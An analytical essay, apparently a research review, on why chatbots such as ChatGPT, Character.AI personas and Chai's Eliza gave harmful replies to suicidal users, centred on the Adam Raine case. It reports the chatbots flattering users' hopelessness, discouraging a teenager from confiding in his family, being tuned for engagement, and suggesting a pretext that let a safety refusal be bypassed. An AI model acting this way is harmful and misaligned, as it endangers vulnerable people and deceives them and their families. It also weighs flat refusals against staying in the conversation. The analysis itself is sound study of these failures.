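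The similar totals suggest that the main problem is something all three characters share, which could be the underlying model, Character.AI's own instructions or the design of the app. If it were the individual character, the best friend should have been much safer than the bully. Liao and colleagues say their data can't separate these shared causes. Role-play itself could also be a cause. In some of the published extracts, the best friend narrates its replies like a novel, with lines such as "Marcus' chest tightened", and a model writing a story may treat a user's plan as part of the plot.

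A character's assigned role is also a poor guide to how a model will play it. The Character.AI therapist mocked a simulated father for his drinking after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, whereas Sophie Rottenberg's therapist persona, "Harry", urged her to see a professional.

The results for the other chatbots make it harder to blame companion personas in general. Replika, another companion app, reached the threshold of five harmful behaviours in 77 percent of conversations, but Grok 4.3, a general chatbot tested in its default mode without a companion persona, reached it in 83 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 36 percent, GPT-5.5 in 17 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10 percent. The exact figures deserve some caution because six outside experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviours but not the labels, which GPT-5.4 assigned. It may have labelled GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model,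 too leniently.

### Memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of memory using real users' conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

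The models answered with no context, then with a student's full chat history, then with a short memory profile that a model had written from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
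| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, the short profile increased sycophancy far more than the full history did, even though everything in the profile came from that history. So information about the students can't fully explain the increase. In the two models where the team checked, sycophancy also didn't depend significantly on how well the model could describe a student's personality.

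The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the remembered facts. They didn't test the instruction without a profile, so they can't be sure. If they are right, much of what looks like an effect of memory is an effect of the system prompt. Some models also became more sycophantic after unrelated, machine-written conversations that contained nothing about the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

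The content of the memory mattered more in a second experiment. Two of the models explained political issues with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the more its explanations reflected them, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale from no understanding to very accurate understanding. Similarly, if a user has spent weeks describing themselves as a burden, a chatbot that accurately understands this belief might frame its advice around it without ever stating that it agrees. This is a guess, because nobody in the study was asking about suicide.

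The researchers also had to build their own memory system, because companies don't let outsiders test theirs. The study's uneven results are consistent with OpenAI's remark, quoted by Willison, that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases but perhaps not broadly.

Remembered text can also protect people, as with the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the company gave them average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. It also trained the model to use them cautiously. The same earlier message, "I'm a burden to everyone", could lead to a more sympathetic endorsement in one system and a safety check in another, depending on how the company stores the message and instructs the model to use it.

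### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company didn't say how many messages this takes or how often it happens.

A model's behavior can degrade over a long conversation because its input changes, even though its parameters stay the same. The input comes to include more and more of the model's own replies, which act as evidence of how this assistant talks. If the assistant has already agreed several times that things are hopeless, another agreement is a plausible next line.

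An invented example shows how quickly harmful replies can build up in a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot has a 10 percent chance of endorsing a user's hopelessness in each reply until it first does so, and each endorsement doubles the odds of another. The chance per reply rises to 18 percent after one endorsement, 47 percent after three and 78 percent after five. Over 20 replies, the chatbot has an 88 percent chance of endorsing the user's hopelessness at least once.

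More conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its failure rate stays the same. A chatbot that fails once in a thousand replies would fail about every three days with someone who receives 300 replies a day, and Raine probably received more than 300 a day towards the end.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models in conversations far longer than usual. A simulated user kept pursuing a harmful request, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. The requests concerned medical advice and weapons, not self-harm. Depending on the model and the request, 85 to 100 percent of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38 to 61 percent by the sixth reply and to 15 to 44 percent by the fifty-first.

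In one comparison, the user's messages became less openly harmful while the replies kept getting worse. That suggests the earlier conversation influenced the model, although a mild message can still serve a harmful request. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline, because the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's own concessions all grew together. People in crisis don't usually behave like determined adversaries, so the decline may be a different size in their conversations.

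Anthropic has tested how its models respond to conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages, in 56 percent of scenarios with several turns, and 36 percent of the time when it continued real conversations. Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent in the scenarios and 70 percent on the real conversations. Both models did worse on the real conversations, in which an older Claude had sometimes already responded badly, than in the scenarios. One would expect this if bad replies earlier in a conversation encourage more bad replies, but the two tests use different material, so the gaps can't measure that effect precisely.

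Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. This doesn't fit a simple account of gradual decay. Replies to emotional disclosures tended to fall far from the assistant character, and replies to practical questions close to it. In one conversation, Qwen played a criminal and answered every harmful question until the user asked for some ordinary explanations. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

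A model may respond strongly to what the user has just written and still do worse in long conversations, because the user's messages change over time. Someone who hears for weeks that only the chatbot understands them may start to write as if that were true. The chatbot's earlier replies would then influence its later ones through the user's messages, as well as directly as part of its input. Experiments with scripted users miss this effect because the scripted messages don't change in response to the chatbot.

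Long conversations don't always make a chatbot more agreeable. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested one open model, OLMo 2, with the help of practising therapists. The model appeared to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors for suicide, which is also a failure, but not one caused by more validation.

Someone can use a chatbot for months without having a long conversation, because opening a new chat removes the earlier messages from the input unless memory brings some of them back. An investigator would have to know where a chat began to judge whether its length contributed to one of ChatGPT's replies to Raine. The timing of his case gives mixed support to the idea that long use contributed. The replies that discouraged him from confiding in his mother came in March, when he was using ChatGPT for hours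 a day. But ChatGPT had already written approvingly of an "escape hatch" in December, so heavy use wasn't necessary for a reply that made suicide sound like a comfort.

### Whether training is still to blame

People who blame training can accept all these findings and still object that settings only bring out what training left in the model. An instruction to match the user's mood would do little harm if the developer had trained the model to ignore it when someone is suicidal. Differences between models support this objection. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than Grok 4.3 with the same simulated users and the same 20 turns. OpenAI reported in 2026 that updates, including changes to training, had improved safe replies by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since a rise from 20 to 30 percent and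 one from 60 to 90 would both count. But it suggests that developers can reduce the problem without shortening conversations.

Lu and colleagues likewise blame training in part, concluding that it steers models towards the assistant character but only "loosely tethers" them to it. When they applied the Assistant Axis to base models, it already promoted helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants, so later training seems to build on characters that the model learned in pretraining. On this view, a model drifts in an emotional conversation because of a weakness that its developer's training failed to remove.

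Training matters, as the objection says, but a tendency that appears only under a company's chosen settings is also caused by those settings. The memory experiment shows why knowing a model's default behavior isn't enough. Without context, GPT 5.1 was more sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 41 percent compared with 30. Adding the memory profile made Gemini much more sycophantic and had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. Someone who had tested the models only without memory would have wrongly concluded that GPT 5.1 was the riskier one to use with memory.

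With a memory profile, roughly 75 in every 100 of Gemini's replies were sycophantic, and about 30 of those would have been sycophantic without it. The other 45 or so required both the profile and a model that responded to it in this way. The company could have prevented them by leaving out the profile and its instruction, or by training the model differently, so the profile and the training were both but-for causes. It makes no sense to ask what share of those 45 was due to training, because removing either cause would have prevented all of them.

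OpenAI controls both ChatGPT's training and most of its settings, so whether training or settings caused a problem mainly affects which repair the company should try first. It can change the system prompt within hours, as it did in April 2025, but retraining takes longer. The cause matters more when one company trains the model and another writes the companion's instructions, because each can blame the other. It also matters when the user supplies the setting, as Rottenberg did by pasting in the prompt that created Harry.

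## The view that product decisions are responsible

OpenAI's critics see little point in dividing the blame among training, system prompts and memory when one company controls all three. The Raine family's lawyers, Edelson PC, treat them as means of carrying out OpenAI's product decisions. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the real cause was OpenAI's choice to pursue engagement (how much people use ChatGPT and how often they return) and to release GPT-4o too early. It calls Adam Raine's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

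*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the whole industry. It concludes that accountability belongs with the design and incentives behind chatbots, not just with how a chatbot handles a crisis. The researchers interviewed 18 American adults who already used general chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. They valued a listener who was always available and didn't judge them, but they also described dependence and one-sided validation. The study can't show that the incentives caused the dependence, because nobody in it used a chatbot built without those incentives.

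Product decisions affect a chatbot's replies through the causes already discussed. OpenAI's desire for more users affects what GPT-4o writes only if the company changes a reward signal, an instruction, a feature or a safeguard, or releases a model that already has the problem. So critics have to show that the company made a particular decision and that a different one would have led to different replies.

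### The written rules on suicide

The lawyers' main evidence of intent is a series of changes to OpenAI's written rules.

| Date | OpenAI's text | The lawyers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | "provide a refusal" when a user requests content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | "should not change or quit the conversation"; "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Staying in the conversation became the main directive |
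| February 2025 | "should never change or quit the conversation"; "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | OpenAI stopped prohibiting the subject and only urged caution |

The lawyers read the 2022 rule too broadly. It covers requests for certain content, and someone who writes "I want to die" hasn't requested any. The published document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, was also incomplete. OpenAI said in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that it was sharing only the portion about political and controversial topics, so it may have had other guidance for users in crisis. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December 2022. OpenAI also says it has trained its models since early 2023 to answer such users with supportive language. If so, it began moving away from flat refusals more than a year before the lawyers say it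 did.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The lawyers argue that its instruction to stay in the conversation took priority over its ban on encouraging self-harm. OpenAI ranked the ban higher, because users and developers could override the instruction to stay but not the ban. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, calls the two instructions contradictory. Strictly, they aren't, because a person can keep talking to someone in despair without encouraging them to die. But together they gave the chatbot no way to end a conversation that was itself doing harm.

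The lawyers also allege that when GPT-4o launched, the rules forbade ChatGPT from asking users what they intended. The May 2024 text doesn't support this, as one of its defaults was to ask clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The February 2025 version does, in a passage on illicit behaviour, ban asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

That version also dropped self-harm from a list of disallowed content and covered it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the plaintiffs' summary of their amended complaint, says this downgraded the ban to a duty to prevent "imminent" harm, which would let ChatGPT help unless someone was dying at that moment. But as Ostrovsky (2025) noted in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, OpenAI kept the ban elsewhere in the document. OpenAI gave it the highest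 level of authority and illustrated it with a chatbot refusing to discuss suicide methods.

The lawyers have a better argument about tone. In February 2025 OpenAI asked for replies that begin by acknowledging the user's feelings, and changed its instruction that the model "should not" quit the conversation to "should never". The lawyers say ChatGPT followed a formula of acknowledging, reassuring and continuing when it told Adam he didn't owe his parents survival, and the reply does fit that pattern. But in the same passage OpenAI also told the model to avoid normalising harmful behaviour and to encourage people to seek support when appropriate. GPT-4o could have learned the warm opening more thoroughly than the limits, since the opening suits nearly every emotional conversation, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

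### From a rule to a reply

Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* separates what OpenAI wants to achieve from "what actually showed up in the user's chat box". A written rule is evidence only of what OpenAI wants. It affects the model when someone turns it into training data or puts it into a prompt, and much can go wrong in the process. In 2023 OpenAI described its guidelines as instructions for the human reviewers who rated replies, and compared this process to training a dog.

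The timing also weakens the claim that the May 2024 rules shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI published the rules, called the Model Spec, five days before the model's launch. It said then that it hadn't yet used the document in its current form, though parts came from documents it had used for RLHF. The new text therefore almost certainly had no role in GPT-4o's original training. Older guidance with similar wording may have had one, and OpenAI could have used the Model Spec in later updates. In February 2025 it still warned that its models in public use did "not yet fully reflect" the document.

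OpenAI intended the Model Spec partly as a guide for the people who produce RLHF data. If the Spec told them to prefer replies that keep a distressed person talking, the reward model would learn that preference from their choices. An outside researcher who examined those choices might see a human taste for comforting replies, when the raters were following company policy. Preference training would then reward such replies because of a product decision.

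In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models follow their makers' rules. They took 46 statements from the February 2025 Model Spec and wrote 20 test prompts for each. An OpenAI model judged about 76 percent of its own replies compliant. The researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad replies, so this isn't the rate in everyday use.

Ahmed and colleagues examined, among other rules, the instruction to prevent imminent harm, which the Raines' lawyers criticise as too weak. Most models scored badly on it, often because they gave more help than the rule asks for. It calls for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording. Their finding supports the lawyers' view that OpenAI wrote poor rules for emergencies, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wrote them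 to increase engagement.

### Would refusing have been safer?

The lawyers want OpenAI to bring back the flat refusal. One reply is that refusing to talk can abandon a person at the moment they ask for help. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec gives examples of bad answers to someone who says they might kill themselves. In one, the chatbot says it isn't comfortable with the subject and changes it. In another, it only tells the user to find a therapist and gives a hotline number.

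Clinical research supports talking about suicide openly. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found that asking people about suicidal thoughts didn't significantly increase those thoughts in any of them. For the experiment in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 high school students a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7 percent of those who had been asked and 3.9 percent of the others reported having suicidal thoughts since the first survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who had been asked seemed less distressed than those who had not.

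A refusal may also leave some people with nobody to talk to. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends.

This evidence supports asking someone directly about suicide, but not hours of sympathetic conversation with software that encourages secrecy, and neither Dazzi's nor Gould's work involved chatbots. In a September 2025 open letter quoted by Edelson PC, a group of clinicians proposed a middle course. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to a person's suicidal thoughts by immediately explaining that it isn't human and can't give the support the person needs, and then directing the person to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line.

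The choice between refusing and staying in the conversation also matters less for the worst replies than the lawsuit implies. Offering to help write a suicide note broke the rules of 2024 and 2025, and plausibly would have broken those of 2022. A rule requiring refusal would have made more difference to replies like the one about an "escape hatch", which sounds caring and doesn't clearly break a ban on encouraging self-harm.

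The plaintiffs point to the increase in Adam's chats, and in the share containing self-harm language, after the February 2025 change. In January, he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6 percent contained self-harm language. By March he had about 200 a day, with self-harm language in 11 percent, and by April about 300, with 17 percent. But he had also bought a subscription in January, and he made several suicide attempts in March and April. A worsening crisis or the chatbot's replies could have driven the increase. If the new rules were responsible, use by other distressed people should have risen in the same weeks. OpenAI has the data to check this but hasn't published it.

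### Counting the users who come back

The best evidence on engagement comes from a November 2025 New York Times investigation. Its reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describe OpenAI as having in effect turned a dial that made ChatGPT appeal to more people but also made it riskier for some. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* says that they and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

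According to The Decoder's summary of their findings, the share of users who returned each day or week became a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o on users. A version known internally as "HH" did best because people came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management overruled them. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it returned to the March version, which was also sycophantic, but less so.

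The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine. These figures show that the harm extended beyond the cases in the lawsuits, but not how often it occurs or how much the pursuit of engagement contributed.

OpenAI denies that it wants to keep people talking. In August 2025 it wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention," and said it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. In October, when Altman announced a version with more of GPT-4o's friendly personality, he said the company wasn't "usage-maxxing". The same month, according to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5 percent by year's end.

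The denials and the reporting are partly compatible. A company can track return rates and sincerely regard them as a sign of usefulness, because someone may return to a chatbot that fixed their spreadsheet. But a lonely person who returns because the chatbot has become their only confidant counts the same way. In the dispute over HH, the tone team had noticed a problem that return rates couldn't show.

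The April decision let a sycophantic model reach the public. Both that decision and the model's training were necessary causes of what users experienced that week. The decision can't explain the replies to Adam Raine, who died before the update. OpenAI's earlier use of return rates might help explain them, if it influenced which versions of GPT-4o the company released that winter.

### The week of testing

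The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, to beat Google, which planned to present a new Gemini model the next day. According to the complaint, Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and the company squeezed months of planned testing into one week. An employee later told reporters that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had not cut corners on safety, but that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

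Even if the allegation is true, more time might not have helped Adam. According to the complaint, OpenAI shortened testing by a team that was looking for catastrophic risks, and such testing needn't cover a teenager who talks about suicide for months. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5 is more relevant. It gives GPT-4o a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single messages, but only 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before its release. Because the scores come from two different tests, they can't show how much of the drop came from conversation length, but they do suggest that OpenAI had lacked multi-turn tests.

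OpenAI's choice of what to test for probably mattered more than how long it spent testing. In its post-mortem on the April 2025 update, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Harm to a user in despair falls outside that category. OpenAI didn't announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models.

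GPT-4o had also been public for almost 11 months when Adam died. OpenAI could have run longer tests and updated the model at any point in that time, so a rushed launch can't excuse or explain the gap in testing. The decision to leave GPT-4o in use without such tests seems at least as important as the decision to launch it early.

### Alarms that nobody answered

The allegation about monitoring depends least on any theory of training. The law firm Edelson PC says OpenAI's software rated 181 of Adam's messages more than 50 percent likely to contain self-harm content and recognised injuries in photographs he sent. The firm also says that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", and that nobody at OpenAI intervened.

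They argue that the company could have acted because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and blocks some requests for images. But ChatGPT sometimes refused Adam's requests about suicide too, so OpenAI had built refusals for both subjects. Refusing one request is also different from noticing a pattern over months and acting on it.

The system also missed things, including Adam's last photograph, which it gave a self-harm score of zero. The plaintiffs' own figures suggest that it missed many messages too. If 17 percent of about 300 chats a day contained self-harm language in April, that is roughly 50 a day, but the lawyers counted only a little over 20 flagged messages a week. The 17 percent figure may include harmless uses of certain words, or the software may have overlooked most of what he wrote. Even a company that acted on every flag would have missed much of this material.

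Companies have a reason to be careful about acting on a single flag. OpenAI has estimated that in a typical week, 1,500 of every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, a classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 who aren't. Only about one in eight flags would be correct, and calling the police about every flag would frighten thousands of people and might stop some from talking honestly.

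That problem largely disappears when the software flags the same person hundreds of times, as it did with Adam. Even a very cautious policy could have sent his case to a human reviewer. OpenAI could have done this and kept its rule about staying with the user, because a review wouldn't have required ChatGPT to refuse or end a conversation.

If the allegation is accurate, a review could plausibly have prevented the later replies, whatever made the model write them. It's harder to know whether it would have prevented his death, because a reviewer would have had to understand the danger and reach someone who could help in time.

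### When the business metric is the reward

In the spring of 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the death of a man in his thirties whom it called Pierre. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a character on the app Chai. Xiang reported for Vice that Eliza had seemed jealous of his wife and had told him they would live together "as one person, in paradise" (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023). His widow believes he would be alive if he hadn't talked to it. Only parts of the conversations are public, and he was in distress before they began.

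Chai's language model was a version of GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. A Chai co-founder told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging.

The company described some of that work in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-world Engagement with Millions of Users*, by Irvine and colleagues (2023). They trained a reward model on labels taken automatically from users' behaviour, including whether they kept talking. When someone sent a message, the chatbot wrote several replies, and the system discarded those the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, this method increased the average length of conversations by up to 70 percent and the share of users who came back by more than 30 percent.

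Selection of this kind can greatly change what users see, even though the chatbot's parameters stay the same. Suppose a chatbot writes a possessive reply 5 percent of the time, and the reward model always scores such replies highest because they keep people talking. If the app picks the best of four replies, the user gets a possessive one 19 percent of the time. If it picks from 16, the user gets one 56 percent of the time.

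A reward for continued conversation could also favour some replies that a reward for approval explains poorly. A person who takes a chatbot's advice to call a crisis line may stop typing, so such a reward could count good advice as a failure. ChatGPT suggested to Adam Raine that their chat be the first place where someone saw him, which invites more messages. A reward for continued use could teach a model to reply this way, though that doesn't mean OpenAI rewarded such replies.

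In the system that Irvine and colleagues describe, human feedback and the pursuit of engagement can't be separated as causes, because the company wanted longer conversations and trained the reward model on signs of them. It is less certain whether this system selected Eliza's replies to Pierre, because neither the paper nor the press reports identify the version he used.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT directly on return rates or conversation length. The thumbs-up signal of April 2025 rewarded approval, which may go along with continued use but isn't the same thing. According to the New York Times investigation, managers used return rates to help choose which version to release. This selection is much cruder than Chai's, because a reward model can score every reply, whereas a comparison of versions gives the company only a few numbers about each one. Still, a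 company that repeatedly releases the version with the highest return rate can move its chatbot in the same direction without training on return rates.

The press reports about Character.AI and Nomi don't identify the reward signals used to train those apps' models. To find out how common Chai's arrangement is, an investigator would need to know what each company rewards in training, how heavily it weighs each signal, and which numbers its managers check before a release.

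## The view that users' actions and prior risk are responsible

All the explanations so far attribute the incidents to something a company built or decided. On November 25, 2025, OpenAI filed its formal answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. It denies that ChatGPT caused his death and points to his history and the way he used the product.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI argues that Adam was in danger long before he used ChatGPT. Besides the suicidal thoughts he had reported, the company says he had a history of depression and was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts, according to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, in OpenAI's account, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to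 people, including some he trusted.

OpenAI also argues that the teenager broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he intentionally worked around the safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions, even though ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times.

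Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the sentence in which OpenAI's lawyers summarise these points. They wrote that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", it resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The words "in part" leave room for other causes. Defendants often list every defence they might need, and a jury could accept that Adam misused ChatGPT and still find the product defective.

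OpenAI's public statement of the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), is much gentler. It refers to "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" but doesn't mention misuse or the terms of use. In December OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts under seal, so more may become public if the court agrees.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". PolitiFact reports that Character Technologies has also denied the claims against it in the Setzer case. However, a search found no filing in which the company or Google makes a similar argument about a user's conduct.

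The 100 referrals are OpenAI's most concrete evidence that ChatGPT tried to protect him. That would be roughly one referral for every four of the 377 messages that OpenAI's software flagged, though the two sides may be counting different things. It is less clear whether the referrals could have worked. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human, which these tools don't provide. ChatGPT also referred Sophie Rottenberg to professional help, but according to the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, it never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist about her suicidal thoughts.

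In May 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets the company's reviewers alert someone the user has chosen in advance. Wilcox called it a small step in the right direction, but said it puts the responsibility back on the user.

### Getting past a safeguard on purpose

Blaming the user can mean that they deliberately bypassed a safeguard, that they steered the conversation without meaning to, or that they would have come to harm anyway. Proving one of these does not prove the others.

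To show that a user deliberately circumvented a safeguard, OpenAI would need a log in which ChatGPT refuses, the user writes something they know to be untrue, and ChatGPT complies in its next reply. Replaying the conversation without the untrue message could confirm that the message caused ChatGPT to comply. The family's own complaint contains an exchange like this from March 2025, in which Adam got past a refusal by giving a harmless reason for his question.

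Edelson PC argue that ChatGPT itself had suggested that reason. Shortly before, it had told Adam that it could help if he was asking for such a purpose, and that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. If the extract is accurate, Adam accepted an excuse that ChatGPT had offered him. He still chose to use it, so he may well have acted deliberately, but the safeguard was easy to get around because ChatGPT had told him about the exception.

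Disguise also can't explain ChatGPT's replies on the night Adam died, because he told it outright what his preparations were for. It thanked him for "being real about it" and mentioned the date he had earlier set for his death. He also didn't have to bypass any safeguards for ChatGPT to advise him not to confide in his mother. The lawyers further allege that it often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. Circumvention may account for some of the information ChatGPT supplied, but it does little to explain why ChatGPT validated his despair or discouraged him from telling his family.

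The alleged breach of the terms of use may affect who is liable, but it can't explain a chatbot's reply, because a model doesn't write differently when a user breaks a contract. If the terms ban any mention of self-harm, that is also awkward for OpenAI, which trains ChatGPT to respond supportively to people who say they want to die. If they ban only asking for help to self-harm, they forbid the same requests that the model should refuse.

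The test in product law is whether the maker could have expected the misuse. A law firm's explainer, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, describes the Raines' product claim as about missing safeguards and warnings for "foreseeable use and misuse". OpenAI calls Adam's use unforeseeable. But the Model Spec it published two months before he died lists self-harm instructions as a possible harm, and OpenAI had by then been training its models to withhold such instructions for two years.

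Companies train models to refuse people who may not accept a refusal, so they should expect some users to disguise their requests. It would be a weak reply for OpenAI to say that it foresaw the request but not the disguise. Fortune (2025) reported on a watchdog's tests in which safeguards failed under little pressure. Rottenberg only had to ask a third time to get her note, and many models abandon a correct answer after a single objection.

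### Steering without meaning to

A user can also shape a chatbot's replies without trying to get around its safeguards, because a person in despair tends to write despairing messages. In March 2025 ChatGPT told Adam that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see." The Raines' lawyers present this reply as an attempt to displace his family. In the complaint, they mention only that Adam had described feeling close to ChatGPT and his brother. PolitiFact, which obtained part of the transcript from the family, reports that Adam had also written that his brother wasn't really friends with him, but "friends with what I show him", and that ChatGPT knew more about him than his brother did.

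Adam raised the idea that his brother didn't know him, and ChatGPT repeated it in more polished words. This supports OpenAI's complaint that the lawsuit quotes the chats selectively. The reply was still not a good one, because ChatGPT could have questioned the idea but instead went on to present itself as the friend who had seen everything.

An investigator trying to show that a user steered a conversation would need the full log to see who introduced each theme. They would then have to rerun the conversation with the user's messages reworded, to see whether the replies changed to match. The order of themes matters in Mathias Habib's case. According to LBCI, his parents say his first question about Stoicism was whether it was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. They say ChatGPT then led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism over three months. Their account would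 be weaker if the log showed that Mathias asked about Nietzsche first, but OpenAI would have trouble arguing that he steered the conversation there if ChatGPT raised Nietzsche unprompted and kept returning to nihilism.

In some exchanges, Adam clearly wasn't directing the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find what he had left out and stop him, ChatGPT argued against it. The lawyers also allege that it once gave him information about methods without being asked.

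Some evidence shows how much replies depend on the model when users' messages stay the same. OpenAI had clinicians compare 630 replies from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The newer model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers. If users' words largely determined the replies, changing the model should have made little difference. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and chose conversations likely to go wrong, so the figure may not apply to ordinary use. But it means that many of GPT-4o's bad answers were avoidable, even given what people had written.

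Users do influence what chatbots say, but it is hard to treat this as a rival to the other explanations, because a user's despair can make a chatbot's replies more despairing only if the chatbot tends to follow the user's mood.

### Harm that would have come anyway

OpenAI's argument about prior risk concerns Adam's death, not ChatGPT's replies. To support it, the company would need evidence of how Adam was doing before he used ChatGPT, what treatment and support he had, and how people in a similar condition usually fare. Chat logs contain some of this, but much of it would have to come from medical records and people who knew him.

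His message about having been suicidal since he was about 11 is strong evidence that ChatGPT didn't create the risk, but much weaker evidence that he would have died in April 2025 anyway. By that account he had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years, and he died seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. This timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, because he had also lost his grandmother and his dog, and a young person's condition can worsen for many other reasons.

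Some of the danger to Adam arose after he started using ChatGPT, so it can't count as prior risk. The four attempts he described to ChatGPT in March and April put him at very high risk, but they came after months of conversations, and the family alleges that he used information from ChatGPT in the first. OpenAI can't use these attempts to reduce its own responsibility without first showing that ChatGPT had no part in them.

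The evidence that he had reached out to others suggests that people around him may have missed chances to help. It also shows that he was still looking for help from people in the weeks when, the family says, ChatGPT told him it was wise not to open up to his mother.

Prior risk and a harmful reply can both be necessary causes of the same death, if the reply leads someone already suicidal to act. So Adam's illness doesn't prove that ChatGPT did him no harm. A product that answers people in crisis has to be safe for unusually vulnerable people.

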